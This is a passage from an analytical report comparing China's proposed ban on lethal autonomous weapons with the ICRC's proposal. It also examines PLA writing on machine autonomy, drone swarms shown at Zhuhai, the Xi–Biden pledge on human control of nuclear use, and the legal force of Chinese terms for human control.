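The ICRC's proposal also combines a ban with regulation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Either characteristic is enough for a weapon to be banned. A weapon is unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain how it functions and what effects it will have. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants effective supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate the weapon or, where necessary, have it destroy or disable itself.

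All the weapons in the table are hypothetical. The loitering munition hunts rocket launchers over the farming valley from the earlier example while an operator watches its video. When jamming cuts the link, it keeps attacking. The gun protects a warship from missiles, and its crew can switch it off. The swarm consists of forty drones that attack enemy soldiers and vehicles, and one officer can recall them all. The learning weapon also has an abort command, but the weapon changes its targeting criteria after every flight in ways its users cannot predict.

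| Weapon | Features present | Under China's paper | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Lethality | Acceptable if reliable and lawful in use | No ban, but not for use near the valley's farms |
| The same munition with its link jammed | Lethality, no termination, and autonomy from then on | Neither class | No ban on the type, but it breaks the limits unless it disables itself |
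| Close-in defence gun | Lethality | Acceptable if reliable and lawful in use | No ban, and within the limits on the open sea |
| Swarm that picks its own targets | Lethality | Acceptable if the recall works and the attacks are lawful | Ban, because it targets people |
| Weapon that learns in the field | Lethality, evolution | Probably neither class | Ban, because it is unpredictable |

The two proposals agree most closely about the gun. It attacks objects that are always military targets, in a place without civilians, while a crew watches it. The ICRC reports that armies already use most autonomous weapons under roughly these conditions, and that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception. So most autonomous weapons now in service could probably meet China's requirement about suspension without changes.

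China and the ICRC differ most over the swarm. China asks the GGE to distinguish weapons used against people from weapons used against equipment, but its own test does not use this distinction. A swarm that identified enemy soldiers accurately would be further from China's unacceptable class than an inaccurate one, because it would not kill regardless of targets. The ICRC would ban both, partly because a person's legal protection can change in a moment. A soldier who drops her rifle and raises her hands can no longer lawfully be attacked, but a drone that matched her to a target profile ten seconds earlier may not detect the change.

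China's test requires all five features, so a weapon that learns in unexpected ways is unacceptable only if it also has the other four. For the ICRC, such learning can by itself make a weapon unlawful, because users who cannot foresee the weapon's effects cannot limit them as the law requires.

China's conditions are stricter than the ICRC's in one respect. If the munition loses its link and then disables itself, it meets the ICRC's conditions but not a strict reading of China's, because no human suspended it. Rejecting the munition for this reason would be unreasonable, and Chinese delegates have since spoken of self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation. But accepting it means reading the 2022 requirement to be that the weapon stops, rather than that a person can stop it.

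### Would the ban cover anything?

An army would have little reason to want a weapon with all five features. It would attack its owner's soldiers as readily as the enemy's, nobody could stop it, and it would become harder to predict the longer it ran. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a failsafe for shutting it down, or if it could tell legitimate targets from others and had even limited human involvement. She thought a ban on these terms could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything else, including some fully autonomous weapons. Bode and colleagues call the threshold "extremely high" and object that it leaves out troublesome systems with less autonomy.

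The Chinese military's own vocabulary supports the objection. Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. A weapon that works as the dictionary describes is outside the unacceptable class because it distinguishes enemy targets and so does not kill regardless of target.

In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Many journalists called it the first use of autonomous weapons in battle, though the manufacturer's chief executive says that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. Even if the panel's account is right, nothing suggests that the Kargu-2 attacked regardless of targets or taught itself new abilities, so the best-known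 suspected case of an autonomous attack would not meet China's test for an unacceptable weapon. The dispute also shows how difficult enforcement would be, since investigators examining a wreck may not be able to tell whether the weapon had a working abort command when it was used.

The other main objection is that the ban would prohibit something already illegal. Existing law forbids weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that kills regardless of targets is an extreme example, and it is unlawful whether or not it also learns. Sixteen of the 32 combinations include indiscriminate killing, and China's ban would cover only one of them. The ban would at best repeat a small part of existing law, and at worst support the argument that governments considered the other fifteen combinations lawful because they did not ban them. A clause stating that existing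 law still applies would remove most of that risk.

China responds by citing the blinding laser protocol, which governments adopted in 1995, before armies had used such lasers widely. The ICRC counts it among the most effective humanitarian bans for that reason. A narrow ban on a weapon that hardly exists can therefore be worth having, because armies can give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. A ban that repeats existing law can also help, because governments do not have to argue case by case about whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and designers know in advance what they may not build.

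The comparison with the laser protocol is weaker on the wording of the ban. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Adding an off switch to such a laser, or training soldiers to aim it only at other soldiers, would not exempt it. Under the cumulative reading of China's test, either change could take a weapon out of the banned class. China could have followed the protocol more closely by banning lethal autonomous weapons that have one specified feature, such as the impossibility of termination.

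Agreeing on a core ban first could also help, because the CCW works by consensus and a government that resists a broad ban might accept one on weapons it never meant to build. Others could then add to it. China left room for this by making its list open and writing that the two classes should not hamper further discussion of the definition. The landmine precedent is somewhat encouraging, since governments began with restrictions and later agreed on a full prohibition. However, they did so outside the CCW, and several major military powers, including China, have not joined. Even a core ban may be too much for the present talks, given that the word "prohibitions" was dropped on the last night of the November 2026 conference.

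Chinese delegates dispute that almost no weapons would count as unacceptable under China's test. They have told interviewers that technology could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Improvements in AI since 2018 make the test's autonomy and self-learning features more plausible. They make the other features little more plausible, because better AI gives an army no reason to leave out the abort command or to want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately. Bode and colleagues think that China's concern is mainly geopolitical, and that a ban could help it restrain better-armed rivals. If so, a ban limited to weapons that no rival wants would do little to restrain them.

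The paper sets requirements for acceptable weapons but would let each country decide how to apply them, and it states no rules for the fourteen combinations between acceptable and unacceptable. These gaps weaken the best reply, which is that China always meant regulation to cover whatever the ban did not. When Bode and colleagues wrote in early 2023, they found no publicly accessible Chinese law or other measure against developing autonomous weapons.

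### Stopping a weapon in time

The power to suspend a weapon at any time is the most concrete requirement in the paper. Engineers can test for it by sending the command and checking whether the weapon stops. But an operator controls a particular strike only if she learns of it early enough. She needs time to notice the problem, judge it and send the command, and the command needs time to reach the weapon.

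Suppose the loitering munition starts its dive a thousand metres from the lorry with the irrigation pipes and flies at 50 metres a second, so it hits the lorry in twenty seconds. If the operator first sees the lorry when the dive begins, needs twenty seconds to recognise the pipes and has a link with a one-second delay, her command to suspend the attack arrives a second too late. If the munition must send her the picture thirty seconds before it dives, her command arrives 29 seconds before impact. Both versions meet China's requirement because she can suspend them "at any time", but only the second gives her enough time to save the farmer's lorry.

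The close-in gun leaves much less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres to the ship in five seconds, and the gun has to fire well before then. A sailor has time to switch the gun off, but hardly any to check whether the radar track is really a missile. Most of her control comes earlier, when the crew decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby. The crew can make that decision carefully, and it may be the best control anyone can have over such a gun, but it is different from the power described in China's paper.

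The difficulty with the swarm is the number of strikes. Like the officer with four drones, an officer in charge of forty may get more pictures in a minute than she can judge. She could recall the whole swarm, but that would stop any lawful attacks along with the mistaken ones, perhaps while her own troops are under fire. Officers in that position will probably use the recall less often than they should. A command that stopped one drone at a time would let her stop one attack without calling off the rest, but it would not give her more time to judge the pictures.

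As in air defence, suspension is still valuable after a first mistake, because recalling a swarm that has hit one ambulance can keep it from hitting another. That is a good reason to require the feature on every weapon that can carry it, even though a recall after the first strike does not help the people already hit.

Experience with air defence suggests that operators' power to intervene can weaken even if nobody removes it. Bode and colleagues describe operators who often have only a time-limited veto, and whose role has become both minimal and more complex. They find that meaningful control requires a better understanding of the system and the situation, and more capacity to scrutinise the system's output, than these operators have. China's paper asks for "comprehensive and systematic training", which could help operators understand the system, but even a well-trained operator could have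 only five seconds to intervene.

The Chinese version of the ICRC (2021) position would cover part of the problem, because it calls for 有效的人类监督 (effective human supervision) and 及时的干预和停用 (timely intervention and deactivation). 及时 ("timely" or "in time") means that the intervention has to come soon enough to matter, not just that the command is available "at any time".

The ICRC also insists that the user judge the legality of possible strikes before activating the weapon. Because she does not know which target will trigger a strike, she must make sure that every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. An officer could not send the swarm into a town relying on her ability to stop it if something looked wrong. China's criteria for acceptable autonomous weapons include the duty of precaution, so a Chinese lawyer could reach the same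 conclusion from the requirement to comply with IHL, but not from the requirement that humans be able to suspend the weapon.

Taken literally, the requirement for that power rules out weapons that lose their radio link but allows weapons that act too fast for an operator to exercise it. The jammed munition fails the requirement as soon as its link drops, even if it then circles over empty fields for an hour without finding a target. The gun and the swarm meet it throughout, including in the seconds when no operator could react in time.

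## How much autonomy Chinese military writing accepts

China's diplomats call for weapons that humans can suspend at any time. Chinese officers and military scholars, writing for domestic readers, pay more attention to how much authority a machine should be given before a mission. Their answers depend on the level of war, whether the weapon is used for attack or defense, what it targets, the pace of events, and whether operators can still reach it by radio.

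### People at the top, machines below

For their CNA study, Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected 52 articles published between 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of the articles, and five other outlets linked to the Party, the government or the PLA published the rest. Authors from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter of the 52 articles.

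Most of these authors expected people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, where leaders decide when to start fighting, what plan to follow and when to stop. At the tactical level, they expected people to have only limited control over the machines. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex. Pollpeter and Kerrigan give widely varying examples.

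| Author and date | Left to people | Left to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Li Xu, October 2019 | Commanders at all levels decide, begin operations and issue orders | Possibly acting without control once a commander has decided when and how to use them |
| Two authors in a defence newspaper, June 2019 | Deploying forces, targeting, assigning missions, defining success | Reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment |
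| Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, January 2020 | Setting goals and supplying software and data | Carrying out orders and accomplishing the mission |
| Li Minghai, January 2019 | Eventually, no place in the loop | Strategic decisions, using neural networks that improve themselves |

The June 2019 article leaves targeting to people and reconnaissance to the weapon. But if the weapon has to find the target, people can only have chosen a type of target or an area to search.

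Even the line drawn at the strategic level may be temporary. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defence University, based the forecast in the table on the 2016 win by Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go is a poor model for war because both players see the whole board and neither can break the rules.

The tactical half of CNA's finding is less firm than the study's summary suggests. In the relevant chapter, Pollpeter and Kerrigan write that there is less consensus about the level of war at which people will directly control autonomous systems. One article apparently called for human control of autonomous weapons throughout the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Readers cannot check who took this position, the strictest one, because the study's footnote names a book chapter about Chinese emigrants, evidently by mistake. CNA also found the articles by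 searching for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", so the study probably overrepresents authors who are enthusiastic about the idea.

Texts from the last two years support the claim about strategic decisions better than the claim about tactical ones. On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* still insisted that final decisions belong to human commanders. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes newer Chinese work that has software do more of a headquarters' work. In a 2026 article in a Chinese military digest, Deng Xiaolin and two colleagues present generative AI as a way to produce information for decisions before anyone asks for it. In March 2026, Li Teng and colleagues analysed in a command and control journal how AI could strengthen the whole decision cycle. Yuan summarises the result as intelligent sensing, judgement, decision-making and action.

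This work shows that PLA authors no longer confine AI to collecting information. It does not establish that they now want less human control in battle, because an engineer can speed up all four steps without specifying who approves the shot. The safest conclusion is that PLA authors still mostly want people to run the war, and still disagree about how much of each battle people should run.

### Autonomy for attack as well as defence

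Autonomy is easiest to justify when a ship or base is under missile attack, partly because a defensive gun only needs to fire at objects flying towards it, and only while they keep coming. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun of the National University of Defense Technology accept supervised autonomous weapons in this case, and Yuan Yi and colleagues would put intelligent systems in command.

Accepting autonomy on these grounds is close to existing practice in many navies, but some Chinese authors value it most for attack. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su 2024) appeared in *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, as part of a series to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare. The US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute translated it in 2024. Its co-author Zhao Xiangang is probably the National Defence University scholar who wrote the 2023 essay on formations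 of crewed aircraft and drones.

Zhao and Su argue that ordinary drones depend on a fixed program or on commands from the rear, adapt badly, and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets. In their view, intelligent drones could find a target, identify it, decide and act "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". They could circle over an important area for a long time and strike a valuable target as soon as it appeared. Zhao and Su also describe small machines, dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery deep into enemy territory, that would approach a chosen target by themselves or attack it directly.

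Somebody must decide before launch which area the drones may patrol and what they may attack, but nobody has to confirm the target they find. This allows the drones more autonomy than the 2023 essay does, in which the commander of a formation confirms "key events". The drones would still fall outside the class of weapons that China proposed to ban in 2022, because they distinguish between targets and so lack at least one of that class's five features.

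Other authors in CNA's sample also connected autonomy with attack. One called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of warfare. Another wanted to hide autonomous weapons over a wide area in advance and use them for surprise attacks at a suitable moment. The need to react within seconds helps justify autonomy in a gun that defends a ship, but it is a weaker justification for a weapon lying in ambush, because someone may have had weeks to review its orders.

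Editors at a service newspaper chose this signed article to instruct sailors, so it is better evidence of accepted thinking than most essays on future war, though it is not an operating manual. In a companion article, Zhang Long predicts that weapon networks with a weak centre, or none, will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". Zhang combines this prediction with the older doctrine that soldiers and ordinary people determine how a war ends.

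### People as targets

An obvious limit for a military author to propose would be that software may select radars and launchers as targets, but never people. The ICRC wants that limit written into law.

Zhao and Su do not draw that line. They list attacks on "key or core personnel" among the advantages of small intelligent machines, reasoning that losing such people would disrupt an enemy's plans and cause shock and confusion. In the translation, the machines also release "high-energy chemical weapons". If the original term means toxic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined, prohibits their use as weapons no matter who approves the target.

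Their two examples are weak support for letting a machine choose. One is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Zhao and Su call the MQ-9 drone "semi-intelligent", but a crew flies it remotely, and people selected Soleimani and ordered the attack. The strike shows the value of good intelligence and a drone that can wait overhead. The other example is a "Killer Bee", a robot smaller than a hand, which they say was on display at a CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Their description closely matches the fictional miniature killer drone in *Slaughterbots*, a film that opponents of autonomous weapons showed there as a warning, and Zhao and Su seem to have mistaken that drone for a real one.

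Some Chinese authors worried about machines that kill people. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found three recurring ethical concerns: AI may be bad at distinguishing civilians from soldiers, killing at a distance may numb those who do it, and responsibility may be hard to assign. More accurate sensors would address only the first. None of the three concerns amounts to a rule that machines may attack equipment but not people.

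### Fast threats and fleeting targets

The argument from speed applies to missile defence, where the threat is fast, and to the attacks that Zhao and Su describe, where the target appears unexpectedly and the chance to hit it is "fleeting". In those attacks, sending pictures to a headquarters and waiting for an order wastes part of that time.

Suppose a car carrying an enemy commander will be in the open for ninety seconds, between a tunnel and a town. The drone's picture takes two seconds to reach an officer, she needs forty to judge it, and her order takes two more to return. That leaves forty-six seconds for the missile, which needs thirty, so the strike can succeed with human approval. If the car is in the open for only sixty seconds, approval comes too late and the commander escapes.

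An escape may matter a great deal, but the army can look for another opportunity, whereas the crew of a ship hit by a missile cannot try again. The officer might also use her forty seconds to notice that the car is the wrong one or that a school bus is behind it. The argument from speed therefore supports autonomy much more strongly in defence than in attack, although Zhao and Su make it mainly for attack.

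Writers who expect machines to take over are usually thinking of a third kind of speed, that of the whole battle. Some in CNA's sample expected AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or less. One wrote that people would remain in the chain of command but face a battlefield "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate". On this view, the handover of authority does not depend on a particular emergency, and there is no point at which a commander would take it back.

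### When nobody can reach the weapon

Zhu and Long value autonomy as a way to counter jamming. Zhao and Su go further, with drones that would operate without control from the rear even when the communications link works. Giving drones authority in advance solves the problems of both delay and jamming, which probably explains its appeal to a navy whose drones may operate far from shore.

Xiao Xingfu of the PLA Naval Research Academy wanted people to be able to intervene, which requires a communications link to the drone. His text could be reconciled with Zhao and Su's by a rule for when the link fails, such as an order to break off the attack or a limit on how long the drone may continue. Zhao and Su's account of surprise attack contains no such rule.

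At the GGE in September 2026, China's delegate apparently also wanted approval before launch to count as human control, but pointed to small weapons that shut themselves down when they lose contact. The naval article needs a similar safeguard, because authority that expires at a set time would leave much less to the machine than authority that lasts until its battery runs out.

### The swarm at Zhuhai

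Chinese arms makers describe control in similar terms when they show their products. Ma Jun, a reporter for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, toured the 2024 Zhuhai air show and described the exhibits in *在珠海航展走进未来无人化战场* (2024) ("Into the future unmanned battlefield at the Zhuhai air show"). The state-owned electronics group CETC showed "Swarm 2", a vehicle that carries 48 drones.

Ma compares the exhibit to a strategy video game, and the opening description of the game sounds like an autonomous attack: the player chooses the units, then the target, and the program organises the assault itself. In CETC's video, the operator draws an area on a screen with a mouse, chooses the number of drones and their formation, selects "area search" and presses start. The drones take off, form a line and plan their own routes to leave no gaps. The operator makes no adjustments while they work.

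A person thus decides where to search, how many drones to use, what formation they fly in and when they begin. The officer with the square on her map did almost the same, except that CETC's drones were only searching. Ma's other tasks for them are flying in low past defences, acting as decoys and avoiding threats. None of these is a strike, and the demonstration does not show whether a person would have to approve one.

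Ma goes further in describing future swarms, which would send some drones ahead to find targets, share what those drones saw, and then evade the enemy, attack with armed drones or overwhelm the defences by numbers. A true swarm would have no central drone to shoot down, and the surviving drones would divide the lost drones' tasks among themselves. In this description, the swarm itself chooses between evading and attacking. A person may still have to approve the attack, but Ma does not include that step in the sequence.

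Humans had a more visible role in other exhibits at the same show. A pack of four-legged "machine wolves", two of them carrying rifles, climbed steps and scouted under a commander's control. The makers claim that a pack can have up to thirty wolves and work within two kilometres of its command vehicle. The VU-T10, a tracked robot with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles, works by remote control. In these accounts, the machines use autonomy mainly to move and search, and those displayed with guns have an operator.

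Experts Ma interviewed described how that could change. In the simplest arrangement, a scouting drone reports a target to a control cabin, which sends an armed drone. In a more advanced one, every drone reports to a higher command system, which compares the targets' importance with each armed drone's distance, ammunition and remaining flight time, then orders the most suitable drone to strike. Eventually an "intelligent command system" would combine all the sensor data, make the decisions and issue the strike orders itself. Each drone would still be following an order, so its maker could truthfully say that the drone does not decide for itself, even if the order came from software.

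The newer systems that Yuan lists include uncrewed vehicles for combat support and robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Vehicles described as "combat support" may still carry weapons. Companies at arms fairs also have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to show journalists a human operator. These descriptions are evidence of how Chinese firms and newspapers like to present control, but they do not prove that the PLA has a swarm that can attack by itself, or that it has forbidden one.

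### Nuclear weapons

The clearest limit came from China's leader, Xi Jinping, and not from a military author. When he met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the official English translation of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

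The Chinese text reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. 应维持 means "should maintain", 由人类控制 means "controlled by humans", and 核武器使用的决定 means "the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". In the official translation, the phrase means that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grammar also permits "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which keeps humans in control as well.

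In its next sentence, the American account adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither the Chinese text nor its translation includes this, which is odd because China had been using the same adjectives about military AI since 2021. Beijing may have wanted its account to record only the nuclear point. The only promise about military AI in both accounts is therefore the one about nuclear use.

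China gives up little by making this promise. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites research for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute that places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command in between. The Party already limits this power to a few generals, so it has little reason to delegate it to software. Nuclear decisions are also rare enough for people to approve each one.

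### What the promise leaves out

The sentence covers the decision but not the information leaders base it on. Suppose radars and satellites detect several objects rising from the sea. Software discards some signals as false, estimates that the rest are missiles, predicts where they will land and ranks three possible responses. A leader reads the screen and chooses the first. A human has controlled the decision, as both governments promised, even if the software mistook a satellite launch for missiles.

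The United States had already made a broader commitment on its own. Saalman reports that its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" covers at least part of the work on warnings. China did not make the same commitment at Lima. Less than three weeks after the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing AI in nuclear command takes more than keeping a human in the loop.

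The gap matters more as China improves its early warning. Alex Lewis Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, cites an American assessment that China is building sensors that would let it launch after detecting an attack but before any warhead explodes. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched because of a false alarm, the person who gave the order would break that pledge while believing that China was keeping it.

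Chinese scholars saw benefits in using AI for nuclear early warning before Lima. A 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* suggested that AI could screen incoming data, separate real warnings from false ones and offer commanders possible responses, which would give leaders more time. This is a serious argument, because a tired analyst may also misread a radar screen. But other Chinese experts warned in the same year that an enemy could feed the system misleading data, and there are few real nuclear attacks for a model to learn from.

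Most views Chinese experts have published since the agreement are cautious. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways AI in nuclear command could increase the risk of escalation. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, wrote the same year that opaque systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the machine's judgement in an emergency. Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI for nuclear command and stress human intervention, but finds little public information about how far China has integrated AI into its nuclear command.

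Others write mainly about the danger from the United States. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of the AI-enabling of US armaments on China–US strategic stability"), argue that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear arms, which could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Despite this danger, they want China to greatly improve its own ability to fight intelligentized (AI-enabled) war, as well as promote international rules.

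In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, the Tsinghua University scholar Sun calls the Lima agreement a "clear red line" and describes its principle as keeping nuclear weapons always under human control. That is broader than the text the leaders agreed on. A nuclear missile whose software chose its own route or target after launch might violate Sun's version, but it would comply with the Lima text if a person had decided to use it.

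The agreement also implies a clearer boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons than exists. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and the agreement applies only when it carries a nuclear one. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* reports growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur such boundaries. A *PLA Daily* article of July 2021 gave the example of conventional drone swarms, which might break through air defences and destroy the forces that China needs for nuclear retaliation. The agreement does not require a person to approve the swarm's targets, even if one of them is a nuclear early-warning radar.

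China's November 2025 white paper on arms control did not repeat the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that Xi had made a year earlier. It calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Saalman treats this return to a broader formula as a sign that China's position may change. That may read too much into the wording, because "all relevant weapons systems" presumably includes nuclear weapons. But the white paper was the natural place to repeat Xi's commitment, and it is easier to dispute whether a weapon is "relevant" than whether it is nuclear.

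China and the United States may since have reached a wider agreement than the one in Lima. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's account of a conversation, and "involved" is weaker than the verb used in Lima, because an operator who draws a search area and presses start is "involved" in whatever the drones do next. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower agreement, covering major strikes, and adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

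## Whether the Chinese terms carry legal and ethical weight

The word "involved" in the American account of the Shenzhen agreement leaves open what an officer must do, and the Chinese terms for control raise the same doubt. Four questions help to measure how much weight such a term carries:

- Does a binding text contain it?
- Does it settle who must do what, and when?
- Does it make an identifiable person responsible?
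- Does it limit force for the sake of the people attacked, or only for the benefit of the attacking army?

The first three questions are mainly about law and the fourth is mainly about ethics.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I passes all four. The protocol is a treaty in force, and China joined it in 1983. The article requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to refrain from attacking if they expect excessive harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Other articles make commanders responsible for breaches they knew about and did not try to prevent.

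If the officer with four drones sees a school bus where she expected a launcher, the law already settles most of what she must do, but not whether her drones need an abort command. No article expressly forbids building drones without one, even though nobody could then call off the attack after launch.

A government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' announcements that they would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, which China's statements on human control mostly lack because they are appeals to all countries. China's 2021 position paper asks countries to keep the weapon systems concerned under human control, rather than promising that the PLA will.

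### How the Chinese terms do

| Term | Binding text | Who does what, and when | Responsible person | Limit for the sake of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop (人在回路) | None known | Only where an author names the step | None | None |
| Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) | None known | Divides work, not authority | None | None |
| Meaningful human control (有意义的人类控制) | None known | In part: Tsinghua's glossary has people confirm critical steps | An aim of scholars who use it | Yes, in Wang Zhitao's version |
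| Human primacy (以人为主, 由人主导) | None known | No | None | Implied when Jiang Bin objects to algorithms with power over life and death |
| Controllable (可控) | Only in a phrase about industry | No | None | None |
| Always under human control (处于人类控制之下) | None known, but several government papers | In part: people must be able to halt the weapon | "Humans" in general | In part, through IHL and human dignity |
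| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None, but two leaders affirmed it | In part: a human decides | No post named | None stated |

"Human in the loop" can be the most precise of the terms, but it carries little legal or ethical weight because it describes an arrangement without requiring anyone to adopt it. An engineer who writes that a missile has a person in the loop is explaining how that missile works, and next year's version could work differently without breaking any rule.

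The entry for responsibility in the row on human control comes from China's 2025 submission to the United Nations, which includes the phrase 人类是最终责任主体 ("humankind is the ultimate bearer of responsibility"). China uses 人类, the word for humankind, where a military regulation would name a commander or an operator, and humankind cannot be prosecuted.

The best evidence of an ethical limit is in the same submission, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025, official English version). It calls for military AI to respect human dignity and human rights, and asks countries to "strive to reduce collateral casualties". In these passages, a government addresses the people whom the weapons may harm. But "strive" sets no minimum, and "collateral casualties" covers only people who were not targeted, so enemy soldiers are covered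 only by the general language on dignity and humanitarian law. China also leaves each country to write laws and ethical guidelines that suit its own conditions.

### The National Defense Law

China's National Defense Law, whose revised version has been in force since January 2021, is binding but has no clause on AI or on human control of weapons. In the Chinese text, Article 34 uses the characters 可控 when it makes 自主可控 a guiding principle for the defence industry, but the phrase there refers to independence from foreign suppliers.

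In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), an article on how China's arms industry treats the law of armed conflict, Gerald Mako writes that Article 70 of the National Defense Law affirms China's duty to observe relevant treaties and thereby incorporates its commitments under that body of law. His paraphrase omits Article 70's opening words. In the English text that the legislature publishes through China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the duty applies to China "in its military relations with foreign countries".

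Those words could cover war, since attacking a country is one way of having relations with it. But the article is the last in a chapter that otherwise covers military exchanges, peacekeeping, escorting ships and arms control. On a narrower reading, it requires China to honour its agreements with other governments and has little to do with how a drone crew picks a target. Mako's reading is possible, but the text alone does not establish it.

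Additional Protocol I binds China whatever its domestic law contains, so this point does not affect China's obligations to other countries. It matters more to the officer, who needs to know which rules her superiors can enforce against her. Other articles are more useful for that. Article 23 requires the armed forces to obey the constitution and the law. Article 60 requires soldiers to observe military regulations and carry out orders, and Article 15 gives the Central Military Commission the power to issue both. Under Article 11, public officials who abuse their power or neglect their duties in defence work are legally liable.

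Together these articles could give human control legal force, but only if the Commission has issued an order requiring it. If the Commission ordered that a person must approve every strike near civilians, the officer would have to obey, and a superior who let crews ignore the order could be liable for neglect. Article 38 also provides for pursuing those responsible for the quality of weapons supplied to the forces, which might include a company whose software could not distinguish a lorry from a launcher.

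No published Chinese military regulation is known to mention human control of autonomous weapons. Kania (2020) found in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the Commission had released no formal policy on military AI, and that the PLA had published nothing official on how it tests such weapons. Six years later, Mako reports that Chinese military standards and directives do refer to principles of the law of armed conflict, but he does not quote or name any of these documents. A secret rule is possible, and the Commission's unpublished 2020 outline on joint operations would be a natural place for it.

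Article 446 of China's Criminal Law, which predates these terms, is the domestic law that comes closest to protecting people under attack. It punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in an area of military operations in wartime. It would apply to an officer who sent drones to massacre a village, but it fits poorly when the harm results from a software mistake, because nobody acted cruelly.

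### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that also apply in peacetime. Article 36 binds China, but the United States never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.

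Article 36 does not mention human control, but a review can lead to a requirement for it. Suppose lawyers examine the officer's four drones before the air force buys them. In tests, the software finds launchers reliably but also mistakes one lorry in fifty for a launcher. That is a small risk over a plateau with two lorries, but over a town with three hundred it means about six wrong targets. The lawyers could clear the drones on condition that a person approves each target wherever there is civilian traffic. That condition would protect the lorry drivers more than most of the terms in the table would, provided somebody turns it into an order or a setting that the officer cannot skip.

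The weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 (2016), the campaign group named after the article, told CCW delegates that national reviews were welcome but not a sufficient response to autonomous weapons. A reviewer can accept an error rate of one wrong lorry in fifty without having to disclose it.

According to the commentary quoted in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, Article 36 implies a duty to set up internal procedures, and other parties to the protocol can ask to be informed about them. Few states are known to have such procedures, however, so China's silence is less unusual than it looks. In his earlier article for the Lieber Institute, Mako wrote that China gives very little visibility into its reviews and that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

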